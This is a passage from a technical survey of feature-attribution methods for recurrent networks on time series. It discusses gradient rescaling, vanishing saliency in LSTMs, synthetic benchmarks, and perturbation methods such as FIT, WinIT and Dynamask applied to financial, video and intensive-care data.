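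3. Multiply $\Delta_t$ by $\Delta_i$ to get the new score.

In an invented example with two steps and two features, A and B, only A at step 2 carries a signal, but the existing method gives B at step 2 nearly the same score.

| Masked input | A, step 1 | B, step 1 | A, step 2 | B, step 2 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | |
| All of step 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
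| All of step 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| A at step 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| B at step 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both inputs at step 1 score zero. At step 2, A scores 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 and B scores 1.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. The existing method scored A only slightly above B, but after rescaling, A's score is 12 times B's.

Rescaling works here because masking A changes the whole map, while masking B hardly changes it. It relies on what Feng and colleagues called second-order sensitivity, the change in the scores rather than in the output. Rescaling fails if the network's output is a plain weighted sum of its inputs, because the gradients don't depend on the input values, so masking doesn't change them and the rescaled gradients are all zero. If the scores jump after any edit, rescaling magnifies the jumps. Ismail and colleagues found that rescaling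 didn't help SmoothGrad, probably because SmoothGrad adds noise.

The published algorithm is also inconsistent. The text describes masking feature $i$ at time $t$, as in the example, but the formula masks feature $i$ at every step. Under the formula, each entry in the final map is a score for the step multiplied by a score for the feature. Such a map can represent a box, but if A matters only at step 1 and B only at step 2, it gives high scores to all four combinations of feature and step.

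The method takes a lot of computation. On a 50-by-50 grid, it requires one attribution map for each of the 50 steps and another 50 maps for every step that passes the threshold. The total is 300 maps if five steps pass and 2,550 if they all do. A variant that masks each feature at all steps requires only 100. If the existing method is occlusion of single inputs, each map takes 2,500 runs of the network, so even this variant takes about 250,000 runs per example.

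The numerical results are for the TCN. In the table, a higher precision-recall score is better. The accuracy figure is the network's average accuracy as inputs are replaced, so lower is better.

| Method | Middle Box: precision-recall | Middle Box: accuracy (%) | Moving Box: precision-recall | Moving Box: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
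| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

The improvement is modest. Random scores would have a precision roughly equal to the share of the grid that is informative, which is above 0.35 for the normal Middle Box. If the figures are for that version, the plain gradient was no better than chance, and rescaling raised its precision only slightly above that level.

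For the LSTM, the paper's supplement has only example maps and curves. Ismail and colleagues report a definite improvement in the maps across networks, except with SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP, both of which add noise.

A later test was less favourable to rescaling. For *XTSC-Bench*, Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) generated 120 datasets in the same way, half of them with a single feature, and trained a convolutional network and a small LSTM on each. They compared occlusion and three gradient methods with and without rescaling. The plain methods did slightly better than the rescaled ones on the share of the planted region that appears among the top-ranked inputs, a measure that does penalise missed inputs. Results were mixed on the share of the total score that falls inside the region. Höllig and colleagues pooled the results from the two kinds of network, so rescaling may still have helped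 the LSTM.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, changed the training instead. During training they replace the inputs with the smallest gradients by random values from the normal range, and penalise the network if its output changes:

$$\text{loss} = \mathcal{L}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

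The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $\tilde X$ is the altered input, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are. They report higher precision and recall on time series, and less fading of the scores for early time steps in recurrent networks. They evaluated only gradient-based attributions, but occlusion might benefit too, since the network learns to ignore changes to unimportant inputs, much as in Hase and colleagues' training with hidden words. The method needs twice the memory and, on one image dataset, takes about three times as long per pass through the data.

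### A classifier that ignores time

The benchmark may be too easy for us to learn much about time series from it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) generated three datasets the same way, with a small box in a fixed position. They then trained a ridge classifier, a linear model that gives each position in the grid one weight and ignores the order of the steps. On all three datasets, it classified the test set perfectly, and its weights perfectly separated the informative positions from the others.

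Two more complex classifiers, neither recurrent, were only 72–95% accurate on the Gaussian and autoregressive datasets, and their attributions were mostly much worse. Shapley values for a classifier built on random filters had an average precision of 0.99 on the third dataset but 0.16 on the Gaussian one. Serramazza and colleagues advise against using these datasets to study time series or their explanation.

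Their criticism applies best to the fixed box. A single weight per position can't show where the signal is in each Moving Box example, and the positional designs don't depend on the sign of the signal. But the ridge result shows that the data contain enough information to locate a fixed box exactly, so the trouble comes from what more complicated networks learn or from how the methods explain them. One of the NeurIPS reviewers raised a related concern that the conflation of time and features reflected how the data were generated more than it reflected the attribution methods.

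### Attributions that are stable because they are late

An attribution method can also be tested for consistency, which doesn't require knowing the right score for every input. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) took five real datasets with one measurement per step, including power demand and heart recordings. They put each series into one column of a four-column grid and filled the rest with noise. The grid is about two thirds longer than the series, so the series can be at the top (early), in the middle or at the bottom (late).

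They trained an LSTM, a TCN and a Transformer on all three placements and explained them with permutation, ablation and Integrated Gradients. If the attributions are consistent, the readings in the series should rank in the same order of importance wherever the series is placed. The table shows the results for ablation. Agreement is Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Recall is the share of the real readings that rank among the top inputs when the series is placed early.

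| Dataset | Agreement: LSTM | Agreement: TCN | Agreement: Transformer | Recall: LSTM | Recall: TCN | Recall: Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power demand | 0.87 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Wine | 0.84 | 0.22 | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Italian power demand | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Two-lead ECG | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mote strain | 0.63 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

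The LSTM had the most consistent attributions on every dataset and also the lowest recall. The real series fills 15% of the grid, so choosing inputs at random would have found more of it than the LSTM's attributions did on two of the datasets.

Balestra and colleagues explain that the LSTM's importance accumulates in the last time steps. If later inputs always score higher, the readings are ranked in the same order wherever the series is placed, so the agreement is high regardless of what the readings are. An early series then gets low recall because the noise after it gets the top scores. We can't check whether recall recovers when the series comes late, because the published recall figures for the middle and late placements are identical in every row, which looks like an error.

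The permutation results fit the idea that methods confuse time with features. For the TCN and the Transformer, recall was in most cases close to the 25% that a method would get if it found the right steps but gave all four columns the same score. However, Balestra and colleagues used Ismail and colleagues' code, so a quirk in it could affect both studies.

In a second test, which they call robustness, they swapped the real series with a column of noise and trained new networks. With ablation, agreement between the old and new rankings was 0.58–0.97 for the LSTM, 0.18–0.60 for the TCN and 0.13–0.54 for the Transformer. Some of the disagreement probably comes from retraining, since Nguyen and colleagues' two LSTMs had different scores even though only the random seed had changed.

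### An LSTM that no method could explain

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) compared nine attribution methods on six measures of quality in *Don't Get Me Wrong*. Two of the methods rely on perturbation. These are LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a surrogate model. The researchers left both LSTMs and simple feed-forward networks out of their classification experiments because the scores had been noisy or had vanished in preliminary tests, so this problem was not limited to recurrent networks.

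Löffler and colleagues did include an LSTM in an experiment on segmentation, in which a network labels every time step. The data came from motion and magnetic sensors on an electric screwdriver, and the LSTM read them in both directions. It labelled 85% of the steps correctly, compared with 83% for U-Time, a convolutional network. They also checked whether the high scores for a class fell within the stretches that people had labelled with that class.

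They write that "no method worked reliably on the bi-LSTM". The best method for U-Time, GradCAM, can't be used on an LSTM because it needs a convolutional layer. But KernelSHAP also did badly on U-Time, where its scores looked almost random, so its failure on the LSTM may have little to do with the architecture.

The labelled stretches are a weaker standard than a planted signal because a network that processes the series in both directions can label a stretch using what comes before and after it. High scores outside the stretch would then be correct. Löffler and colleagues recommend using this measure only after other tests have shown that the scores reflect the model.

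### Newer benchmarks

More recent results suggest that an LSTM's attributions on synthetic series need not be close to random. *ShapeX* (2025) introduces a method that computes Shapley values for short characteristic patterns instead of single readings. On two synthetic datasets with an LSTM, its average precision was 0.74 and 0.82. Integrated Gradients reached 0.48 and 0.51, and Dynamask, which learns which inputs to perturb, reached 0.40 and 0.42. WinIT, which measures how predictions shift when a window of readings is removed, reached 0.20 on both. These figures come from the paper that proposes the pattern-based method, and the method suits data whose signal is a pattern. Perturbing a whole pattern at once may also avoid some of the redundancy that makes single readings look unimportant.

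We can't compare these results directly with the 2020 results, because the data and the measures differ. In *xaitimesynth*, Baer (2026) notes that each study currently builds its synthetic data from scratch, and offers a shared software package that generates series with a planted feature and records its position. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses the same kind of data and varies the feature's position across examples, so that a classifier can't succeed just by learning a fixed position.

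## Early inputs that appear not to matter

An LSTM's attributions often concentrate in the last few steps of a sequence, as they did when Balestra and colleagues moved a series up and down a grid of noise. Low scores for the early steps are correct if the LSTM has forgotten them and wrong if it still uses them. We can tell which when all the useful information comes early. A network that predicts well must then be using the early steps, whatever their scores. If it does no better than guessing, it isn't using them, and we should expect low scores.

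Whether an early input appears to matter can also depend on the attribution method. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to that input, while occlusion measures the effect of a large one. In a recurrent network, one of these effects can vanish while the other remains undiminished.

### A memory that small changes can't move

Take a network with one unit:

$$h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + 3x_t)$$

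Give it one informative input followed by ten zeros. The table shows the final state for different values of that first input.

| First input | State after ten more steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.995 |

The network retains the sign of the first input perfectly. But 0.995 is a fixed point, and near it each further step multiplies a small change by about 0.03. After ten steps the product of the step-to-step derivatives is below $10^{-14}$, so the gradient score of the first input is practically zero, while its occlusion score is 0.995. Both scores are correct, but anyone who reads the gradient as importance will conclude that the network has lost its only informative input.

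In the linear one-unit network with $w = 0.5$, by contrast, the gradient and the occlusion score fade together because the early input's effect on the output does shrink over time.

Occlusion can still miss redundant early evidence. If forty early steps all point to the same class, we would have to replace them all together to see their effect.

### Vanishing saliency

*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) argues that gradients fade in LSTMs despite their gates. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues measured the absolute value of the gradient and did not compute occlusion scores. They used the plain gradient to represent more complex methods, several of which amount to modified gradients.

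Their argument drops every term in the step-to-step derivative that contains the recurrent weights. These terms die out if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1, which means that repeated multiplication by the matrix shrinks any vector towards zero. At each step this leaves

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t\,\big(1-\tanh^2(c_t)\big)\,f_t$$

where $c_t$ is the memory cell, $f_t$ the forget gate and $o_t$ the output gate. They conclude that the forget gate controls how much of an early input's score survives.

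However, the formula exaggerates the fading. An LSTM passes its old contents directly from cell to cell, and applies the output gate and tanh only when it reads the cell. Along this path, the factor $o_t(1-\tanh^2(c_t))$ applies once, at the last step, whereas the formula applies it at every step. Suppose this factor is always 0.64 and the forget gate is 0.99. After 70 steps, the formula leaves about $10^{-14}$ of a small change, but the path through the cell leaves 0.32. With a forget gate of 0.9, that path leaves only 0.0004. Whether gradients fade therefore depends on the gates the LSTM has learned, and has to be determined by experiment.

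Ismail and colleagues generated noise with 100 features and 100 time steps and added or subtracted 1 inside a box. The box covered steps 0–30, 30–70 or 70–100. They scored each gradient map $R$ by its overlap with the absolute values of the input:

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

Higher values are better, though a map that correctly ignores the noise can't reach 1, because the noise still counts in the denominator. Accuracy is in per cent, and there are two classes.

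| Network | Early box: overlap | Early box: accuracy | Middle box: overlap | Middle box: accuracy | Late box: overlap | Late box: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 | 53.4 | 0.000 | 98.6 | 0.019 | 100.0 |
| Two-way LSTM | 0.000 | 50.7 | 0.000 | 53.2 | 0.013 | 100.0 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 | 99.9 | 0.001 | 100.0 | 0.002 | 100.0 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 | 100.0 | 0.124 | 100.0 | 0.110 | 100.0 |

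The accuracy columns affect how the overlap columns should be interpreted. With the early box, the ordinary LSTM was barely better than guessing, so it had learned almost nothing from the box, and a map that ignores the box is correct. The same is true for three other datasets, with boxes in varying or multiple positions, where its accuracy was 49–52%.

Everything outside the middle box is noise, so an LSTM with 98.6% accuracy must have used the box, yet the overlap was zero. In the example map, the gradient was visible only in the last few steps, which contained no signal. The low scores for the middle box are therefore misleading. One possible reason for them is that the LSTM had settled on a class by step 70, much as the one-unit network settled at 0.995.

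The overlap measure can be misleading, though. The max-pooling network was almost perfectly accurate, but its overlap was near zero wherever the box was. This network takes the largest value that each hidden unit reaches at any step, so an early signal doesn't have to last until the end. The measure also depends on the size of the gradients. If they are all a hundred times too small, the overlap will be close to zero even if they point to exactly the right inputs.

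An experiment with brain scans comes closer to testing occlusion. People in the scanner did either a gambling task or a memory task, and the networks were trained to classify the task from the activity of 360 brain regions. Each recording had 38 steps from the task followed by 10 steps of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period contained no useful information. Even so, more than 70% of the LSTM's top-ranked inputs came from it.

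Ismail and colleagues then removed the 10% of inputs ranked highest by the ordinary LSTM's own gradients, and its accuracy fell by 2%. When they instead removed the top 10% as ranked by the gradients of the network with input-cell attention, the ordinary LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%. The ordinary LSTM was therefore using inputs that its own gradients had ranked too low. This is better evidence of a wrong explanation than the box experiment, because it shows that removing inputs whose gradients had faded still affected accuracy.

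### Letting every step read the earlier inputs

Input-cell attention changes what the LSTM receives at each step. Instead of $x_t$ alone, it gets weighted averages of all the inputs so far:

$$M_t = A_t X_t, \qquad A_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\big)$$

The rows of $X_t$ are the inputs up to step $t$. The network learns $W_1$ and $W_2$. Each row of $A_t$ is a set of weights that add up to 1. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the LSTM's third input is $0.7x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.1x_3$. In the experiments, the network averaged the rows of $M_t$ into a single vector. Because the LSTM's input at each step includes earlier inputs, an early input can reach the last state without passing through every state in between.

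A NeurIPS reviewer of *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* objected that the method bypasses the problem, since the LSTM's weights still have a vanishing gradient. Another reviewer wrote that the model becomes "more of accumulative rather than sequential". Ismail and colleagues then applied attention at only the last ten steps. Saliency scores lasted longer than in a plain LSTM but still faded, even though the final step could read the box of informative inputs directly. The first reviewer suspected that the sudden switch from raw to averaged inputs had disrupted the LSTM.

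A more practical objection, for someone with an LSTM already in use, is that the network with attention is a different network. It classified the early box perfectly, while the ordinary LSTM was close to guessing. Its clear maps show that it uses early inputs, but not what the ordinary LSTM did.

Saliency guided training, which penalises a network for reacting to inputs with small gradients, leaves the architecture unchanged but also requires retraining. Ismail and colleagues repeated the test with early, middle and late boxes. After ordinary training, an LSTM's precision and recall rose as the box moved later, but after guided training they did not depend on the box's position.

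But scores without this bias can still be poor. The next table shows precision on the ten-design synthetic benchmark, minus the precision of random scores.

| Attribution | LSTM, ordinary training | LSTM, guided training | With input-cell attention, ordinary training | With input-cell attention, guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.113 | −0.119 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.188 | 0.245 |

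For the plain LSTM, all six gradient-based methods had lower average precision than random scores, with or without guided training. Fading is thus only part of the problem on that benchmark. Changing the architecture helped much more than guided training, and combining the two helped most.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, also compared the two remedies, using simulated time series with one measurement per step. In some series, the class depended on a short pattern at the beginning, middle or end, or at a random position. In others, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the underlying waves. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their three LSTM variants.

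| Network | Short pattern | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.4 | 97.5 | 51.6 | 99.8 |
| LSTM with guided training | 82.4 | 90.8 | 53.5 | 91.6 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 93.1 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 100.0 |

Guided training lowered the LSTM's accuracy in three of the four groups and left it near chance on phase, so there was little for any attribution to explain there. Schröder and colleagues found evidence of vanishing saliency in the ordinary LSTM. They recommend the network with input-cell attention when other explanations stay uninformative, and describe its results as consistently reliable.

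The frequency and phase tasks also show that it is not always clear whether early steps should matter. A wave's frequency is a property of the whole series and can be measured from many different stretches of it. No single step is the correct place for a high score, so a map that favours late steps could be accurate for a network that computes the frequency from the last steps.

### Three networks that forecast a share index

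Perturbation gave more consistent results in a study of share prices. In *Investigating Explainability Methods in Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Financial Time Series*, Freeborough and van Zyl (2022) trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU on daily figures for the S&P 500 index from 1984 to 2021. Each network read 92 trading days of prices (opening, closing, adjusted closing, highest and lowest) and trading volume, and predicted the closing price seven days later. The networks had almost the same error on a percentage-like scale, with 1.83 for the simple network and 1.81 for the other two.

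| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Ablation | One figure on one day, replaced by the average of the days before it |
| Added noise | All six figures on one day, each raised by 1% |
| Permutation | Every value of one feature, replaced by randomly chosen earlier values |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole input, moved gradually from a baseline of running averages to the real values |

All three methods that score individual days gave the most weight to the last few days, roughly days 90 to 92. In the LSTM, the days before day 78 mostly had little effect. The GRU used most of the window, though ablation showed little effect between days 4 and 38. In the simple network, important and unimportant days alternated under ablation and added noise, and Integrated Gradients scores alternated similarly between positive and negative. Ablation, Integrated Gradients and permutation, which score each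 feature separately, all ranked volume as the least important feature. Permutation gave it between 1.7% and 4.7% of the total importance, depending on the network.

The low early scores are probably correct here. Changing a figure by 1% and replacing it entirely both had less effect when the figure came from an earlier day, unlike in the one-unit network that settled at 0.995. It also makes sense for a forecast of next week's price to rely mostly on this week's. However, each ablation replaced only one of 552 figures, and neighbouring days have similar prices, so the early days might matter more together than separately. Freeborough and van Zyl suggest that the simple network could do as well with a shorter window. Training it on one would have been a good way to test this.

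The published maps average over many predictions. *Investigating explainablity methods in recurrent neural network architectures for financial time-series data* (Freeborough, 2022), the thesis behind the article, reports that maps of individual predictions were too noisy to use. The study therefore shows that perturbation can give a consistent picture of how a network generally behaves, but not that it can reliably explain a single forecast. Ablation and Integrated Gradients are also more likely to agree because both use averages of earlier days as their neutral values.

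The scores are less clear as evidence about memory. Freeborough and van Zyl conclude that the simple network retained no long-term information, but they also write that it retained more than the LSTM. Freeborough notes a conflict between ablation, which suggested that the LSTM had a poor memory, and Integrated Gradients, which showed a gradual decay over the earlier days. He explains the conflict by arguing that the LSTM can remember distant days but discards them because this improves the forecast. The scores fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the LSTM had failed to learn from the early days.

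A simple network can produce bands without any randomness, although Freeborough and van Zyl interpret the bands as random adjustments by a network that can't retain earlier inputs. Suppose a network has two linear units, one that multiplies its state by 0.8 at each step and another that multiplies its state by −0.8, and the network adds the two states at the end. An input $k$ steps back then has an effect of $0.8^k + (-0.8)^k$, which is zero when $k$ is odd and $2 \times 0.8^k$ when $k$ is even. The network's memory fades gradually, and its attributions alternate because the actual effects of the inputs alternate.

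They also say the GRU's scores are slightly higher for the first few days because the start of a financial quarter is especially informative. But the window moves forward one day at a time, so its first day can fall anywhere in a quarter. The scores may instead be higher because the hidden state starts at zero, which makes the first few steps unlike the others.

Comparing joint and separate permutations directly measures interactions between features. In the simple network, permuting all six features at once changed the output by about as much as the separate permutations added together. The joint effect was 2% larger than the sum in the LSTM and 22% larger in the GRU. One-at-a-time scores therefore miss a sizeable part of the features' joint effect in the GRU.

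In the simple network, the adjusted closing price accounted for 24.1% of the importance and the closing price for 19.8%. These two prices are normally identical for a share index, because the adjustment is for dividends and share splits. If they were identical in this dataset, the difference in importance reflects only how training happened to divide the weight between two copies of one input. Permuting only one copy also creates days on which the two prices differ, and such days would never have appeared in the training data.

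### Freezing and reversing video

Video offers a way to remove information without blanking anything. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, compared a convolutional LSTM, which updates an image-like hidden state frame by frame, with I3D, a convolutional network that treats time as a third dimension of space. They searched each clip for the stretch of frames that mattered most, and perturbed it in two ways:

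- Freezing replaces each selected frame with a copy of the one before it, so the motion stops.
- Reversing plays the selected frames backwards. If frames 4 to 8 are selected, the network sees 1, 2, 3, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 9 and so on.

The mask $\mathbf{m}$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each frame, and values in between blend a frame with the previous one. Gradient descent looks for the mask that minimises

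$$\lambda_1 \lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert_{\beta}^{\beta} + F_c$$

The first term penalises long masks, the second penalises masks broken into many pieces, and $F_c$ is the network's score for the class on the perturbed clip. The resulting mask selects a short stretch of frames that the network needs to classify the clip. Because the mask can select many frames together, this method handles redundant evidence better than occluding one frame at a time.

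The Something-Something dataset has classes such as "moving something up", for which frame order matters. Playing whole clips backwards cut the convolutional LSTM's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.23 to 0.05, and I3D's from 0.43 to 0.09. On KTH, a dataset of six human actions such as running and clapping, both models' scores fell by only 0.06. The next table shows the average mask length and how much further the class score fell when the frames were frozen than when they were reversed.

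| Network | Mask length, Something-Something (of 16 frames) | Mask length, KTH (of 32 frames) | Extra fall from freezing, Something-Something | Extra fall from freezing, KTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional LSTM | 9.9 | 15.2 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| I3D | 6.2 | 10.6 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

The recurrent network relied on longer stretches of the clip than the convolutional one, though we would expect a network that remembers only the last few frames to rely on shorter ones. Mänttäri and colleagues suggest this is because their LSTM passes the hidden states from the whole clip to the prediction layer, so the perturbation has to remove more frames before the evidence is gone. As in the LSTM with max pooling, the network doesn't have to retain information from an early frame until the last step. They report the length of the masks but not their average position, so we can't check whether early frames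 counted for less.

I3D also had about nine times as many parameters as the convolutional LSTM and was more accurate, even on the eleven Something-Something classes that Mänttäri and colleagues chose because the networks performed similarly on them. A mask also doesn't always identify frames that the network's output depends on. In one clip of a person clapping, freezing the selected frames cut I3D's score from 0.999 to 0.026 but left the convolutional LSTM's at 0.997. The LSTM may have recognised clapping from the person's posture, in which case no selection of frozen frames would have made much difference.

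## Hospital records and the choice of a replacement value

When Mänttäri and colleagues froze a video clip, they replaced each removed frame with a copy of the one before it. Researchers who explain predictions from hospital records also have to choose what to substitute for the data they remove. They have tried several kinds of replacement on nearly the same task, so we can compare their results more directly than those of most of the experiments so far.

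The records come from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised data on about 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. In most of the studies, a GRU with 200 hidden units reads 48 hours of data, hour by hour, and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. The 31 features include vital signs, laboratory results and fixed facts such as age.

Hospitals don't take every measurement every hour. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) fills each gap with the last available value, or with a standard value if there is no earlier one. A blood test from hour 30 may therefore fill all the later hours too. Replacing one of these copies leaves the others in place, and a high score at hour 48 may reflect a blood sample taken much earlier.

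### Three replacements for one heart rate

Suppose a patient's hourly heart rates are 90, 100, 110 and 120 beats per minute, and a network's risk score rises by 0.01 for each extra beat per minute in the last hour. We can use occlusion to measure how much the 120 contributes by replacing it with another value and seeing how far the risk score falls.

| Replacement | Heart rate used | Attribution |
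|---|---|---|
| Zero, in standardised data | 85 | 0.35 |
| Average of the last three hours | 110 | 0.10 |
| Value from a generator | 118 | 0.02 |

In standardised data, 0 stands for the average over all patients, which is 85 here. In raw data, 0 would mean that the heart had stopped, and the attribution would be 1.20. The generator is a model that has learned how heart rates usually develop, and it predicts that this one will keep rising.

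The three attributions compare the reading with an average patient's, with the patient's own recent readings, and with the value the generator predicted. A doctor who asks why this patient is at risk probably wants the comparison with an average patient, while one who asks what changed in the last hour may prefer the comparison with the predicted value.

A local average can also equal the reading it replaces. If the window covers one hour on each side, the replacement for the 110 is (100 + 110 + 120)/3 = 110. The reading then gets a score of 0 for any network, because the replacement changes nothing.

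### FIT and WinIT

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, use a generator, but they turn occlusion around. Their method, FIT, keeps the reading it is scoring and replaces the other readings from the same hour. The score of a set of readings $S$ at hour $t$ is

$$I(S,t) = D_{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - D_{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\big)$$

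Here $X_{0:t}$ is all the data up to hour $t$, $p(y \mid \cdot)$ is the network's prediction, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two predictions are. The first term is how far the prediction moved when the readings from hour $t$ arrived. The second is how much of that movement remains unexplained if the network is given only the readings in $S$ from that hour. FIT estimates the second term by drawing many plausible values for the other readings and averaging the network's predictions over them. The values come from a recurrent generator that accounts for the patient's history and correlations between features.

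In an invented example, the predicted risk of death rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in one hour, so the first term is 0.38.

| Only reading known from the new hour | Predicted risk | Unexplained movement | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Lactate | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Blood pressure | 0.15 | 0.53 | −0.15 |

The heart rate explains nearly the whole rise. Blood pressure has a negative score because, on its own, it moves the prediction away from 0.6.

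Keeping a reading instead of removing it helps when evidence is redundant. If heart rate and blood pressure both reflect the same crisis, either one alone explains the rise in predicted risk, so both get high scores. But no score can exceed the first term. If a patient's predicted risk stays at 0.9 all day, no reading gets a positive score, even though something in the record must account for the 0.9.

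FIT also measures a reading's effect only on the prediction made in the same hour. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest that a generator covering several time steps could extend the method to delayed effects.

WinIT, which Leung and colleagues published in 2023, scores a reading by its effects over a window of later predictions. The effect of feature $i$ at step $t$ on the prediction at a later step $s$ is

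$$\Delta_i(t,s) = D_i(t,s) - D_i(t+1,s)$$

where $D_i(a,s)$ is how far the prediction at step $s$ moves when we remove all of the feature's values from step $a$ to step $s$. WinIT then combines these effects over the window.

This method suits records with carried-forward values. Suppose a laboratory reports a lactate level at hour 10, and the value is copied into hours 11 and 12. Removing all three values changes the prediction at hour 12 by 0.30, but removing only the copies changes it by 0.05, because the network retains information from hour 10. The real measurement's score for its effect on hour 12 is the difference, 0.25. Ordinary occlusion of hour 10 might give it a score of zero, because the copies would remain.

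### Masks that blend in a local average

FIT and WinIT score readings separately. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, instead look for a small set of readings that together preserve the prediction. Their method, Dynamask, gives feature $i$ at step $t$ a mask value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 and replaces the reading with

$$m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}, \qquad \mu_{t,i} = \frac{x_{t-W,i} + \dots + x_{t+W,i}}{2W+1}$$

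A mask value of 1 keeps the reading, and 0 replaces it with the average over $W$ steps on each side. Crabbé and van der Schaar also offer a version that averages only the current and past values, and a blur that spreads more widely as the mask value falls.

Gradient descent then looks for the mask $M$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a\,\lVert \text{sort}(M) - r_a \rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,i} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|$$

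The first term is the change in the prediction, the second controls how many readings the mask keeps, and the third penalises masks that jump from one step to the next. In the second term, $r_a$ is a list of zeros followed by ones, with a share $a$ of ones. With four readings and $a = 0.25$, it is 0, 0, 0, 1. A mask whose sorted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. To find out how many readings the network needs, Crabbé and van der Schaar look for the smallest $a$ that keeps the change in the prediction below a chosen limit.

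As with the masks for video frames, searching for a joint set helps with redundant evidence. But if either of two readings is enough to preserve the prediction, the smallest mask keeps only one, and the choice may be arbitrary.

Masks also don't show the direction of an effect, a limitation Enguehard acknowledges in his own method. A mask value of 0.9 for blood pressure means that the network needs the reading to reach its prediction, but it doesn't show whether the reading raised or lowered the predicted risk. Ordinary occlusion does show this, because its scores are positive or negative.

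### Learned replacements, and what they can give away

Enguehard objects to local averages because a time series can contain patterns that repeat over long intervals. In his example, a series has regular spikes followed by one larger spike. Replacing a regular spike with a local average breaks the pattern, which may change the network's output even if that particular spike is unimportant. Another regular spike would be a better replacement.

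He therefore trains a second network, NN, to produce the replacements along with the mask:

$$\Phi(x,m) = m\,x + (1-m)\,\text{NN}(x)$$

$$\min_{m,\,\text{NN}}\; \lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert \text{NN}(x)\rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\Phi(x,m))\big)$$

The first term rewards hiding readings, the second keeps the replacements close to zero, and the third preserves the prediction of $f$, the network being explained. Without the second term, NN could copy the input, and the mask could then hide every reading without changing the prediction.

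The second term discourages copying but does not stop NN from passing on information. NN receives the whole record and is trained to preserve the prediction. It could learn to produce a faint pattern that the GRU associates with death whenever the original prediction was death. The mask would then be nearly empty, even though the GRU had used many readings.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, raise this objection to both blurred and learned replacements, which can stay close enough to the original to reveal the class. The heart rate of 110 that became 110 is an extreme case. Their own method, ContraLSP, makes the replacement resemble a different kind of patient. It sorts the replacement series $x^r$ for many patients into two clusters and trains the replacement network with

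$$\mathcal{L}_{cntr} = \max(0,\; D_{other} - D_{own} - b) + \lVert x^r\rVert_1$$

Here $D_{other}$ is the average distance from a replacement to members of the other cluster, and $D_{own}$ is the average distance to its nearest neighbours in its own cluster. The aim is to make $D_{other}$ smaller than $D_{own}$ by a margin $b$. But the printed formula applies no penalty until $D_{other}$ exceeds $D_{own}$ by more than $b$, so the sign of $b$ looks wrong.

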